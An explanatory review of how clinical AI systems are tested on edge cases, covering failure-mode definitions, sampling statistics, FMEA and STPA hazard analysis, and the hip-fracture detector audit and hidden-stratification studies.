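# Edge-case testing of clinical AI: how failures are listed, how test collections are built, and what they miss

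## Errors, failure modes and edge cases in clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to support or carry out diagnosis, triage, treatment advice, documentation or communication with patients. It can score well on average but repeatedly make errors with particular kinds of patient. Hospitals, researchers and companies therefore list the failures they can foresee and assemble small collections of rare, difficult or dangerous cases to test against. It is unclear how well these lists and collections match the errors that patients encounter, partly because authors use the key terms differently.

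### Three kinds of system

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label or a score. One example detects fractures at the top of the thigh bone on hip X-rays. On 200 films with a fracture and 200 without, it reached an area under the curve of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model*. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the classifier misses a fracture, a patient can be sent home with a broken hip. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, describe hip fracture as the most commonly missed diagnosis on pelvic X-rays,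 and late diagnosis leads to worse outcomes.

A risk predictor uses a patient's record to estimate the chance of a condition that doctors have not yet diagnosed. Hundreds of US hospitals run the Epic Sepsis Model, which raises an alert when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed alert can delay treatment, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay to 4% higher mortality. False alerts distract staff. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 for the model's second version, but most alerts were still false.

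The newest kind of system is the assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text, and sometimes images, that answers in free text. OpenAI launched one for the public, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. Its advice goes straight to the patient, whereas a radiologist can overrule the fracture detector. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient), each in 16 variants, asking how urgently the patient should seek care. In 33 of the 64 responses where the right answer was the emergency department, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

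### Errors and failure modes

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) defines an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, including those inconsistent with expected performance and those that can cause harm if people notice them too late or not at all. A failure mode is a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions. It produces errors repeatedly, often with similar consequences, rather than a single isolated error.

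The ChatGPT Health results show a clear failure mode in asthma cases. The 64 responses to emergencies covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Of the 33 missed emergencies, 28 were among the 32 asthma responses. The other five were ketoacidosis responses, all to the version of the case that included laboratory results. Those five might reflect a second failure mode or chance variation, but one patient description is not enough to tell which.

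Liu and colleagues also count some correct answers as errors if the system clearly reached them by a flawed route. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that learns to detect the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. It answers correctly as long as the cancers in the test carry ink, but it has no basis for identifying an unmarked cancer. They want auditors to treat such correct answers about as cautiously as wrong ones, because the flawed route indicates a high risk of future errors.

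Most tests compare the system's answer with the ground truth, the answer the test counts as correct. Such a test cannot detect a flawed method if that method gives the correct answer in every case. To detect it, the tester needs the same lesion with and without the ink, or some other way to see what the classifier is using.

An error, failure mode or edge case does not necessarily involve harm to a patient. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes AI errors from patient harm, which is injury or damage to health, and from adverse events, which are bad outcomes during or after treatment, whatever their cause. For example, if the software misses a fracture but a doctor spots it, the software has made an error without harming the patient.

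The errors may also differ from human ones. Liu and colleagues attribute 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging to failures of perception, in which the finding was subtle or the reader stopped searching after spotting something else. Software searches the whole image every time, yet it can miss an obvious fracture, such as one in which the bone has shifted far out of place. Kale and colleagues call such misses "inhuman errors". A senior radiologist's list of hard cases may therefore be a poor guide to which cases are hard for the software.

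### Four meanings of "edge case"

The term "edge case" comes from programming. *The enigma of the edge case in healthcare*, a page by the health-IT consultancy Nordic, quotes the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines an edge case as a problem that occurs only at the extremes of a range of values or in extreme situations. Medical writers use the term for patients who are rare, who are difficult for the model, who are in danger if someone misses the diagnosis, or who fall outside the system's intended use (the task, patients, setting and users its maker intends it for).

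It's easy to see why the meanings blur together. Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, open with a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after a short course of the antibiotic Bactrim for acne. The reaction is exceedingly rare. The hospital's early-warning system had learned mostly from lung failure caused by sepsis, pneumonia and injury, and it never raised an alert, while her doctors were considering a lung transplant. She was rare, difficult for the model and in great danger all at once. Other patients pull the meanings apart:

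- **Rare.** Someone with neurofibromatosis type 1, an inherited disease that causes growths along the nerves, is a rare sight in most clinics. The disease is famous, though. It supplied 405 of the 1,167 cases in the "less rare" group of the rare-disease set used in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), and the famous diseases in that group were also the ones with high accuracy. The study could not separate the effect of a disease's prevalence from the effect of how much people have written about it.
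- **Difficult for the model.** A 24-year-old man has had a sore throat for three days, with a temperature of 99.5 °F, and can eat and drink. When the vignette gave only his symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended more care than he needed in 13 of 16 responses. He is about as ordinary as patients get.
- **Dangerous if missed.** Stroke is common, and delay can be disastrous. Ramaswamy and colleagues included it among four textbook emergencies, and none of the 128 responses to those four understated the urgency. A safety test should contain a stroke anyway.
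- **Outside the intended use.** Suppose an older woman falls and breaks her pubic bone, a common injury that shows on the same X-ray as the hip. Software that checks only the thigh bone will raise no flag, and by its specification that is correct. The danger is a hurried doctor who takes the missing flag to mean that nothing is broken.

Ramaswamy and colleagues use "edge" in yet another way, for cases where two neighbouring levels of urgency are both reasonable. Of the responses to these cases, 96.0% were acceptable. The missed emergencies were all among the "clear" cases, which make up the other half of the test. ChatGPT Health did poorly on the dangerous cases, but a reader who took "edge" to mean "dangerous" would conclude the opposite.

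Azhir and colleagues try to combine two of the meanings, rarity and clinical importance, in a "Rarity Index", which divides a score for clinical importance by the condition's prevalence. It has the sensible aim of ranking giant cell myocarditis, a rare and rapidly fatal inflammation of the heart, ahead of milder and more common variants. But the index doesn't show whether a high value comes from rarity or importance. A condition that affects 1 person in 100,000 and has an importance score of 1 gets the same index as one that affects 1 in 1,000 and scores 100, though a tester would want to handle the two very differently.

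An edge case is an input that a tester chooses because it is rare, difficult, dangerous if missed or at the limit of the intended use. The tester should state which reasons apply, because it is safer to keep them separate. An edge-case collection is a set of such inputs, with correct answers and a scoring rule, kept for repeated testing.

### The objection that edge cases are normal

Truong, who writes on AI governance, rejects the term "edge case" in medicine as a "category error". Truong argues that machine learning researchers treat edge cases as statistical outliers, whereas atypical symptoms, several diseases at once and rare catastrophes are normal conditions in a clinic. Truong adds that automated scoring and lay reviewers miss the worst failures because these seem calm and plausible, and concludes that clinicians must govern any test on such cases.

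Good evidence supports the objection about frequency. Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, report that up to about 30% of patients in internal medicine may present atypically. In one study they review, reviewers judged the presentation atypical in 64.1% of patients with a diagnostic error and in 29.4% of those without one. These percentages are uncertain, since only 34 of the 56 papers described how they identified an atypical presentation, and papers on the same disease disagreed. Even so, a group that makes up close to a third of patients is too large to be called outliers.

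The usual defence of the term "edge case" is that it describes a sampling need and makes no claim about the patient. Azhir and colleagues object to the term, and their group's web page, MGH CLAI's *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), states that these patients "aren't edge cases to be dismissed". But their remedy comes close to the usual defence. They propose reporting performance on rare cases separately, as a gap, so a model with 95% accuracy on typical cases and 60% on rare ones has a gap of 35 points. To compute that gap, someone has to mark certain patients as rare and find enough of them.

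I'd put the dispute this way, if the first person were allowed: it is really about two different sampling problems.

 

*Correction: delete the one-sentence paragraph above, which slips into the first person. The text continues here.*

The two sides are partly discussing different sampling problems. If 30% of patients present atypically, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 300 of them, and the tester only has to label them. But testers have to search deliberately for a catastrophe that strikes 1 patient in 1,000. Truong's demand for clinical oversight holds in both situations. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health correctly described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then played it down because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". A lay reviewer could easily accept that reasoning.

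### Why random testing is not enough

If a finding is present in 1 of every 1,000 X-ray studies, a random sample of 1,000 studies has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing no examples. For a sample of 400, the chance is 67%. Collecting 20 examples takes 20,000 studies on average, but a sample of that size has a 47% chance of containing fewer than 20. A tester needs about 28,000 studies for a 95% chance of finding at least 20.

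Failures on these patients are also hard to detect from the average score, because a system that fails on all of them loses only a tenth of a percentage point of overall accuracy. Researchers call this hidden stratification when the subgroup is unlabelled.

Deliberately collecting rare cases solves the shortage, but it changes what the scores mean. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the first version of the model had a sensitivity of 33%, missing about two of every three patients with sepsis. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was only 12%.

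The share of a system's alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common the disease is. If a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 90% of its alerts are correct in a collection where half the cases are diseased, but fewer than 1% are correct where 1 patient in 1,000 has the disease. Sensitivity depends less on how common the disease is, but testing on a collection of unusually subtle fractures still measures sensitivity only to subtle fractures.

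Chance can also strongly affect failure rates measured on small collections. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a study in which 9 of 581 patients were under-triaged, with an interval of 1% to 3%. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on respiratory questions and found severe under-triage in 1 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 3 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5 of 50 from Grok 4.1. The exact interval for 1 in 50 runs from about 0.05% to 11%, and for 5 in 50 from about 3% to 22%. These samples are too small to show which model is safest on this measure.

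Even when a system passes every test case, its estimated failure rate has a confidence interval. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 44 cases, the upper bound is about 7%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a failure, and if a finding is present in 1 of 1,000 studies, collecting that many cases means searching about three million studies.

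The rule requires the cases to be independent. Applied to the 128 faultless responses on textbook emergencies, it gives an upper bound of 2.3%, but those responses covered only four emergencies, repeated with variations. For estimating how many kinds of textbook emergency the system might miss, n is closer to 4. The approximation is inaccurate for a sample that small, and the exact bound is 53%.

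### Three questions for every method

The first thing to check about a failure list or test collection is its coverage, the share of failures arising in use that it includes. Exam-style benchmarks have poor coverage. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports that very few evaluations looked at LLMs writing prescriptions, summarising conversations or talking with patients.

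Detection means that the method exposes a failure a given system actually has. A test collection may include every type of skin cancer and still fail to expose the classifier's reliance on ink, if every cancer image contains ink.

Predictive validity, the last type, is how well a test result forecasts the outcome it stands for, which here is errors in real care. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 52% of responses in a test built on two emergencies. The primary-care review found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2% for other tools, but with different patients and definitions, so both sets of figures can be accurate. Using the 52% to forecast errors in real care would require knowing how often users come to the tool with emergencies like those two, and what they type when they do.

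## Listing failures before testing: expert hazard analysis

Before anyone runs a clinical AI system on a patient, a team of experts can list the ways it might fail. The team goes through each step of the care in which the software will be used, asks what could go wrong and how serious it would be, and ranks the answers. Testers can then look for edge cases that match the highest-ranked failures. The best-known version of this method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), comes from the aerospace and car industries and has been used in hospitals since the early 1990s, according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012). Its obvious weakness is that the list includes only failures the team thought of.

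### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues made FMEA part of a longer procedure, the medical algorithmic audit, which they adapted from a framework by Raji and colleagues for auditing AI within a company. The audit divides the work between the developer, who can change the software, and the user, usually a hospital, which can change only how its staff use it. The running example is the hip-fracture detector, which was trained on X-rays taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) published the detector's audit in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*.

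The audit begins with scoping. The developer states the intended use, and the hospital checks whether it matches how staff plan to use the software. The hospital also writes down the impact it wants, because it knows its patients and delays better than the developer. For the hip-fracture detector, the intended use included both spotting the fracture and acting on a positive result by admitting the patient under the orthopaedic team and, if necessary, ordering more imaging. The intended impact was quicker surgery and fewer needless scans. This step produces two documents, the intended use statement and the intended impact statement. Liu and colleagues also want the auditor to name any outcome so severe that it should never happen, as hospitals do with surgery on the wrong limb.

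Mapping produces the list of failures. The developer contributes the risks it knows from published and unpublished evidence and from the training data. The hospital contributes its knowledge of the surrounding care, including which patients will look unusual on an X-ray, what happens after the software gives an answer, and who might notice if that answer is wrong. The documents for this stage are a map of the clinical pathway, an analysis of the risks in the clinical task, a ranked list of those risks, and a diagram of how data travel from the scanner to the model.

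Next the auditor collects artefacts, which are existing documents and records about the system. The developer supplies a summary of the model, the results of earlier evaluations and a datasheet on the training and test data, and the hospital writes a matching datasheet for its own data. The auditor uses a checklist to record which artefacts they have. Liu and colleagues give the training data itself low priority, because a deep learning model can make almost no errors on the cases it learned from and still do badly elsewhere. They also think an auditor can usually manage without the model's code if the developer provides a way to submit new cases and get answers back. Hospitals do not routinely record the ground truth for each case in live use, so the auditor may have to rely on incident registers and staff feedback instead.

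Testing is the fourth step. Developer and hospital both read through the system's errors and compare its results across subgroups, and whoever has access to the model can also feed it altered or deliberately hard inputs. Many of the subgroups that worry experts are unlabelled in the data, and labelling them takes a specialist's time, so the auditor uses the ranked list to decide what to label first. For the hip-fracture audit, a radiologist classified fracture types in advance by location and by how far the bone had shifted. "Subtle" meant little or no step in the bone's surface, and "severe" meant a shift of more than half the bone's width. The documents from this step are the test results.

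The last step, reflection, is to compare those results with the intended use and impact. The developer can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow the intended use. The hospital can add human checks, stop using the software for certain patients, or stop using it altogether. Liu and colleagues worry that excluding certain patients could legitimise a two-tier service in which some groups get worse care. A summary report contains the failure list, the test results and the decisions, and the auditor plans a repeat.

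Who should do this work is an open question, because it needs clinical and computing skills that medical training does not combine. The example doesn't settle this, because Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the radiologist who carried out the audit, also helped to develop the detector and is a senior author of the audit framework. She had the model, its design documents and its test data, and a hospital that buys a product seldom gets all three.

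### Working through an FMEA

An FMEA is a table in which each row lists one way a step in a process can fail, the cause, the effect on the patient, and scores for how bad the effect is (severity) and how often the failure happens (occurrence). In the hip-fracture audit, both scores ran from 1 to 4. Severity ranged from no injury and nothing to put right (1) to a failure that could injure or kill someone and badly damage trust (4). Occurrence ranged from at most once in six months (1) to several times a day (4).

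The detector cannot read a hip that contains metal, such as a screw, so the system screens those images out first. Of 69,344 hip images from the hospital's archive, 18,981 (27%) contained metalwork. One row below concerns this screening and the other concerns the display of the result. Both rows are invented examples that use the published scales and do not come from the audit.

| Process step | Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Product |
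|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system screens out hips with metalwork | A hip with one thin screw gets through | The screening model saw few such screws in training | The detector reads a kind of image it never trained on and misses a fracture | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| The result appears beside the X-ray | The result arrives late | The hospital network is busy | The doctor has already read the X-ray unaided | 1 | 4 | 4 |

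The scores in both rows multiply to 4, so a possible death ranks equal to a minor irritation. Most teams add a third score for detection, which is high when nobody is likely to notice the failure in time. Suppose the team gives the screw a 4, because no one checks the screening, and the late result a 1, because the doctor can see it happen. The product of all three scores, called the risk priority number, is then 16 for the screw and 4 for the late result.

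The hip-fracture audit left detection out of its risk scores. Most of the risks were hard to detect in the existing workflow, so nearly all would have had the same detection score, and multiplying by it would have done little to change their ranking.

### The trouble with multiplying

FMEA teams more often score from 1 to 10, but the longer scale does not solve the problem. A failure with severity 9, occurrence 2 and detection 4 has a risk priority number of 72, and so does one with severity 4, occurrence 6 and detection 3. The first may kill a patient and the second may mean an extra X-ray, yet both get the same priority. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on an engineering critique by Bowles, point out that 24 different combinations of scores give 72, and that the 1,000 possible combinations yield only 120 distinct numbers.

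The underlying mistake is doing arithmetic on ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than an 8, but the scale doesn't measure by how much. A team could renumber its two worst outcomes 12 and 15 instead of 9 and 10 and keep every outcome in the same order. The deadly failure would then score 96 and outrank the other one, even though the team had no new information about either.

A one-point disagreement about severity also changes the product more when the other two scores are high. A failure scored 3 for severity and 8 on both other scales has a product of 192, and raising its severity to 4 adds 64. A failure scored 8 for severity and 3 and 8 on the other scales also has a product of 192, but raising its severity to 9 adds only 24. Rescoring a mild harm from 3 to 4 can therefore move a failure further up the list than rescoring a grave one from 8 to 9.

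Liu and colleagues accept that the number is arbitrary. They say it doesn't measure safety and shouldn't be used to set a cut-off for acceptable risk, only to rank risks so that the urgent ones get attention first. This answers part of the objection, but a tie between a deadly failure and a trivial one is still a fault in the ranking they defend.

The radiotherapy department in *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* uses cut-offs based on its own experience. It counts scores under 125 as low risk, 125 to 250 as medium and anything above that as high. Eleven specialists agreed the scores by majority. Under these cut-offs, a failure with severity 10, occurrence 3 and detection 4 scores 120 and counts as low risk. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* describes how pharmacists at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital avoided this problem.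 They discussed remedies for any failure that scored 3 or more on any one scale. This gave them more failures to discuss, but it kept them from passing over a grave one because its other two scores were low.

### What the device standard requires

Medical device manufacturers analyze hazards under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. According to a trade article by Ranjith (2026), *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, the parts relevant to listing failures require manufacturers to identify hazards and hazardous situations, then estimate and evaluate the risk of each.

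Ranjith, who works at the drug company Sanofi, thinks most companies still look for hardware faults and software crashes and miss the failures specific to AI. Ranjith's examples, which are scenarios without supporting data, include a model that loses accuracy on older equipment, one whose accuracy falls from 94% to 87% over six months without an alert, and doctors who wrongly override a model's advice because they cannot see the reasons for it.

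The article's most useful advice for testers is to trace each product requirement to its hazard, each hazard to a safeguard, and each safeguard to the test that checks it. Testers can then see which failures on the list have no test case. Ranjith also expects detection scores of 6 to 10 for AI because its failures are often silent, which is consistent with the hip-fracture audit.

The advice on scoring occurrence is weaker. The advice is to take the failure rate from validation data, so 94% accuracy means failure in about 6% of cases. This average can hide higher failure rates in some subgroups, a problem known as hidden stratification. A 6% rate also means one error a fortnight in a small clinic and several a day in a large hospital, which matters if the scale counts events per day or month.

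### Harm without a broken part

FMEA starts from a step or a part that fails. Suppose instead that the screening in the hip-fracture system works perfectly. It spots the screw and removes the image, so the detector never reads it. The doctor's screen shows no fracture flag, as it would for a healthy hip, and the doctor sends home a patient with a break next to the screw, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

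Teams use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents of this kind. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* describes its four steps. The team first defines the losses it wants to prevent and the boundaries of the system. It then draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each action and what information comes back. Next it looks for unsafe control actions, which are actions by the doctor or the software that cause danger when taken, omitted or mistimed. Finally, it works out what could cause each one, such as missing feedback, a misleading explanation or automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily).

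In the screw example, the unsafe action is discharging the patient when nobody has properly examined the X-ray. This happens because a blank screen has two meanings. A message reading "not analysed" would remove the ambiguity. To test for the hazard, testers have to show doctors such X-rays on the real display and watch what they do, because running them through the software alone would reveal nothing wrong.

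A study from another field, *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, traces the difference to the theory behind each method. Engineers designed the older techniques to anticipate component failures, whereas STPA also covers unsafe interactions between working components. Some therefore describe STPA as a superset of the older methods, although teams have to adapt it to each task and should expect to handle more variables. That claim seems slightly overstated. A thoughtful FMEA team could also catch the blank screen by treating the doctor's glance at it as a process step, though STPA makes that step harder to forget.

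Hazard analysis takes people who know the method. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which covers a radiotherapy machine that adjusts treatment as it goes, four medical physicists led the analysis. They worked with a clinical team made up mainly of two physicists and two radiation therapists from the hospital that had bought the machine.

In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, seven staff began the hazard analysis before their clinic had treated anyone with the new system, which none of them had used before. They continued the analysis through the first year of treatments and drew on what they learned. That experience probably improved the list of failures, but because the list partly records what happened, it cannot show how much the team would have foreseen without it.

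### Hazard analysis and language models

STPA seems to suit a chatbot better than FMEA does, because a conversation has no fixed sequence of steps for an FMEA table to list. In ChatGPT Health, for example, one control action is "send this person to the emergency department". The error in the asthma cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested was omitting this advice. Giving it needlessly wastes the patient's time and the hospital's. The advice might also come too late, such as after ten questions about symptoms to someone who is struggling to breathe. A test that scores one answer to each vignette cannot detect this delay, however many vignettes it contains.

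Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, also combined FMEA with language models, using them to look for failure modes that the expert analysis lacked. Medical physicists, quality engineers and software developers asked four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for possible failures in the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool for planning radiotherapy. Because a language model can keep producing new failure modes that never happen, checking which additions later appeared in incident reports would be more informative than novelty alone.

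*Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* tested eight language models directly on pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The researchers varied its known risk factors across 129 invented patients and compared the resulting changes in the models' risk estimates with those from an established prediction model. Agreement scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.81. The researchers call their method "conceptually analogous" to FMEA, but the resemblance is loose because they began with the models' answers, whereas an FMEA team begins with its own expectations of what could go wrong. They also state that the study does not evaluate clinical safety.

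### Comparing the lists with reported incidents

The best direct evidence on FMEA in hospitals concerns drugs. In 2009 Shebl and colleagues recruited two multidisciplinary teams from two large teaching hospitals in one English NHS trust. Each team ran its own FMEA on prescribing, administering and monitoring vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful dosing. The researchers invited 70 people, and 14 took part.

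The teams understood the process well. One researcher shadowed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories, and found the same main steps the teams had mapped.

The teams did less well at listing failures. The trust's incident database held 22 relevant reports from January 2006 to January 2009, and the teams had listed the kinds of failure in 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route. Omitted doses were the most common kind of incident in the database, but neither team listed them.

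The 59% figure is a rough estimate of coverage, because its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 79% and staff don't report every error. But the test was lenient, because the reports dated from the three years before the teams met. Both teams still overlooked something that had already gone wrong repeatedly in their own hospitals.

The teams' scores also matched the database poorly. Staff who reported incidents rated them as causing no harm or minor harm, while the teams mostly scored the matching failures between 5 and 7 out of 10 for severity. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the reporters expected most to recur about once a year. Shebl and colleagues suggest that a reporter has seen how the patient fared, whereas a team has to imagine it and may assume the worst. They found no significant correlation between the two sets of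 scores, but they report coefficients of 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability. A coefficient as high as 0.77 would miss significance only with about seven pairs or fewer, so either the comparison used very few failures or the figure is a misprint.

The researchers also asked the 56 people who had not taken part to comment on the results. Three replied, all of them consultants. One questioned the evidence for the scoring scales and another was content. The third pointed to gaps in the two teams' list, such as checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight, and thought that some failures deserved a much higher priority.

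Two teams given the same process may also write different lists. Shebl and colleagues cite three earlier studies that explored or questioned whether teams' lists would match, one of them on the same two antibiotic teams. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, staff listed 378 potential failures in one hospital's intensive care unit and 184 in another's. The gap may reflect a real difference between the units, since only one was in a government hospital. However, the shorter list contained more failures that the team judged unacceptable, 42 against 18, so a longer list does not necessarily mean a more dangerous unit.

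FMEA also takes time that hospitals may not have. During the six-month trial in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in children's and adolescents' hospital care proposed 19 topics and completed eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the others. Only one of the eight started from a reported adverse event. The rest dealt with new or recently changed processes, a category that would include a new AI system.

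Liu and colleagues acknowledge that FMEA has problems with reproducibility and completeness, but they value it for starting and guiding critical thought. They do not expect it to establish that a system is acceptable or that the team has anticipated every risk. This defence is reasonable as long as nobody treats the finished table as proof of either. It also fits the advice of Shebl and colleagues that teams need sources of information beyond their own experience. The antibiotic teams, for example, would have found omitted doses by spending an hour with the incident database.

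A new AI product has no such database, but its developers can look at published problems with similar systems. They can also examine the product's own errors in testing, as the hip-fracture audit did. The radiologist's scheme of fracture types had revealed nothing alarming. A radiologist then went through the detector's errors one by one and repeatedly found patients with Paget's disease, which distorts the bone, or with badly deformed hip joints. The scheme had no category for these patients, and the detector was wrong in half of their cases.

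## Searching past results for groups of patients the system fails

The radiologist who noticed the patients with Paget's disease was working from existing results, which listed the detector's answer for each X-ray beside the correct one. A specialist can read the errors in such results one by one and look for what they share. A tester can also compare groups of patients chosen in advance, or let an algorithm group the cases and pick out the groups with the most errors. Each method yields suspected failure modes, which someone then has to confirm.

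### Reading the errors one by one

Liu and colleagues call this method exploratory error analysis. The auditor reviews every missed case and false alarm or, if the system outputs a number, the answers furthest from the truth. Comparing these with correctly read cases helps, because a feature found in most of the errors means little if it is just as common among the right answers. When the auditor suspects a pattern, they label every case in the test set that has the feature, including those the system got right, and calculate the group's error rate.

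*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of hidden stratification and used this method to examine a classifier for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. One condition the classifier detects is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and makes it collapse. A radiologist reviewed the errors and saw that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The radiologist then labelled the test set by whether a drain was present.

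The classifier's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. When it reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% if there wasn't. Of the pneumothoraces in the test set, 80% had a drain.

Patients with a drain are easier to classify because the tube is easy to see, and a classifier can learn to detect the tube and ignore the lung. Detecting the pneumothorax in these patients also matters less, because a doctor has already found and treated it. Missing it on a later X-ray does little harm, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The overall score was therefore based mostly on patients who no longer needed the classifier's help.

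The direction of this gap is more certain than its size. If the study had compared both groups with the same films of patients without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be about 0.91 (0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77). The reported 0.87 suggests that the comparison films differed between the groups.

Reading through a system's errors takes less work than labelling every case in advance, and it can reveal groups nobody had thought of. But the auditor has to spot the pattern. If a group in which mistakes are dangerous makes up 1 case in 500, it may contribute only one error, which looks like chance.

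### Comparing groups chosen in advance

In subgroup testing, the tester first chooses groups of patients, then calculates the same measure, such as sensitivity, for each group and compares it with the overall figure. The easiest groups to test are those defined by information already in the records, such as age and sex. A specialist usually has to label groups specific to the task, such as fracture types, scanner models or patients with a medical device in view.

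In a 2019 study, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues searched a hip-fracture detector's results on 643 fractures from the Royal Adelaide Hospital for types of fracture it missed more often. The detector found 98.1% of them overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 fractures through the middle of the femoral neck. Both differences were statistically significant.

A low score for a group can also come from bad labels. In the same study, a classifier for bone and joint X-rays had an AUC of 0.98 on films showing metal hardware and 0.76 on films showing degenerative joint disease. But only 60% of the films with degenerative disease were labeled "abnormal", perhaps because radiologists often leave wear and tear out of their reports. Labels like these can teach a classifier to ignore a finding and can make a correct answer count as an error, so a tester should check them before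 attributing a low score to the software. The researchers thought the gap in AUC had little clinical importance, since degenerative disease is rarely urgent.

The main limitation is the same as for expert hazard analysis, in that the tester compares only the groups someone thought of.

### What the hip-fracture audit found

The detector in the published audit was trained on 45,786 hip images, 4,861 of them with fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues held out another 4,577 images from emergency patients at the same hospital, including 640 fractures, 91.4% of which had been confirmed by surgery. The 400 images on which the detector beat the radiologists came from this held-out set.

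The detector scores each hip and reports a fracture if the score is above a threshold. The team set the threshold at 0.62, using development data to match the sensitivity of the best human reader, as Oakden-Rayner (2021) explains in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*. At that threshold the detector missed 9 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm, for a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. On all 4,577 images, its sensitivity was 94.5% and its specificity was 99.1%.

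The team then ran the detector on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC stayed high, at 0.980, but sensitivity at the 0.62 threshold fell to 75.0%, as the detector missed 10 of the 40 fractures. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 87%, so even its upper end is well below the original figure. The researchers concluded that the detector would be clinically unusable at Stanford with that threshold.

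Oakden-Rayner had no reasonable explanation for the fall in sensitivity, and thought that a model with a steady AUC should also have a fairly steady sensitivity. This isn't guaranteed, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUC unchanged but put every fracture below the 0.62 threshold. Lower scores at Stanford would explain how sensitivity fell while the AUC stayed steady, but not why the scores were lower.

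The team had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to get sensitivity back above 95%. Sensitivity was then 97.4%, and specificity was 87.8%, with five false alarms among the 41 hips without a fracture. Because the team chose this threshold after seeing the results, it would probably do slightly worse on new patients.

The comparisons by age, sex and fracture type at the Adelaide hospital looked reassuring. The detector's AUC was below the radiologists' only for subtle fractures (0.964 against 0.982), but the sample included just nine of these. The earlier analysis had found a shortfall in sensitivity with 38 subtle fractures, so the later results may look reassuring partly because the sample was smaller.

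AUC can also hide a serious error within a group. The AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, yet one of the nine fractures the detector missed was badly displaced. Its score was below the threshold but must have been higher than those of nearly all the healthy hips, so the AUC rounded to 1.000. A radiologist reading the errors could spot this missed fracture at once.

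To investigate that error, the team used saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Across the test, these maps suggested that the detector relied on a smooth curve along the inner edge of the femoral neck, which doctors also use. In the missed case, the displaced pieces of bone happened to form a similar curve. The researchers treated this explanation as a guess because it rested on one error and saliency maps have known faults.

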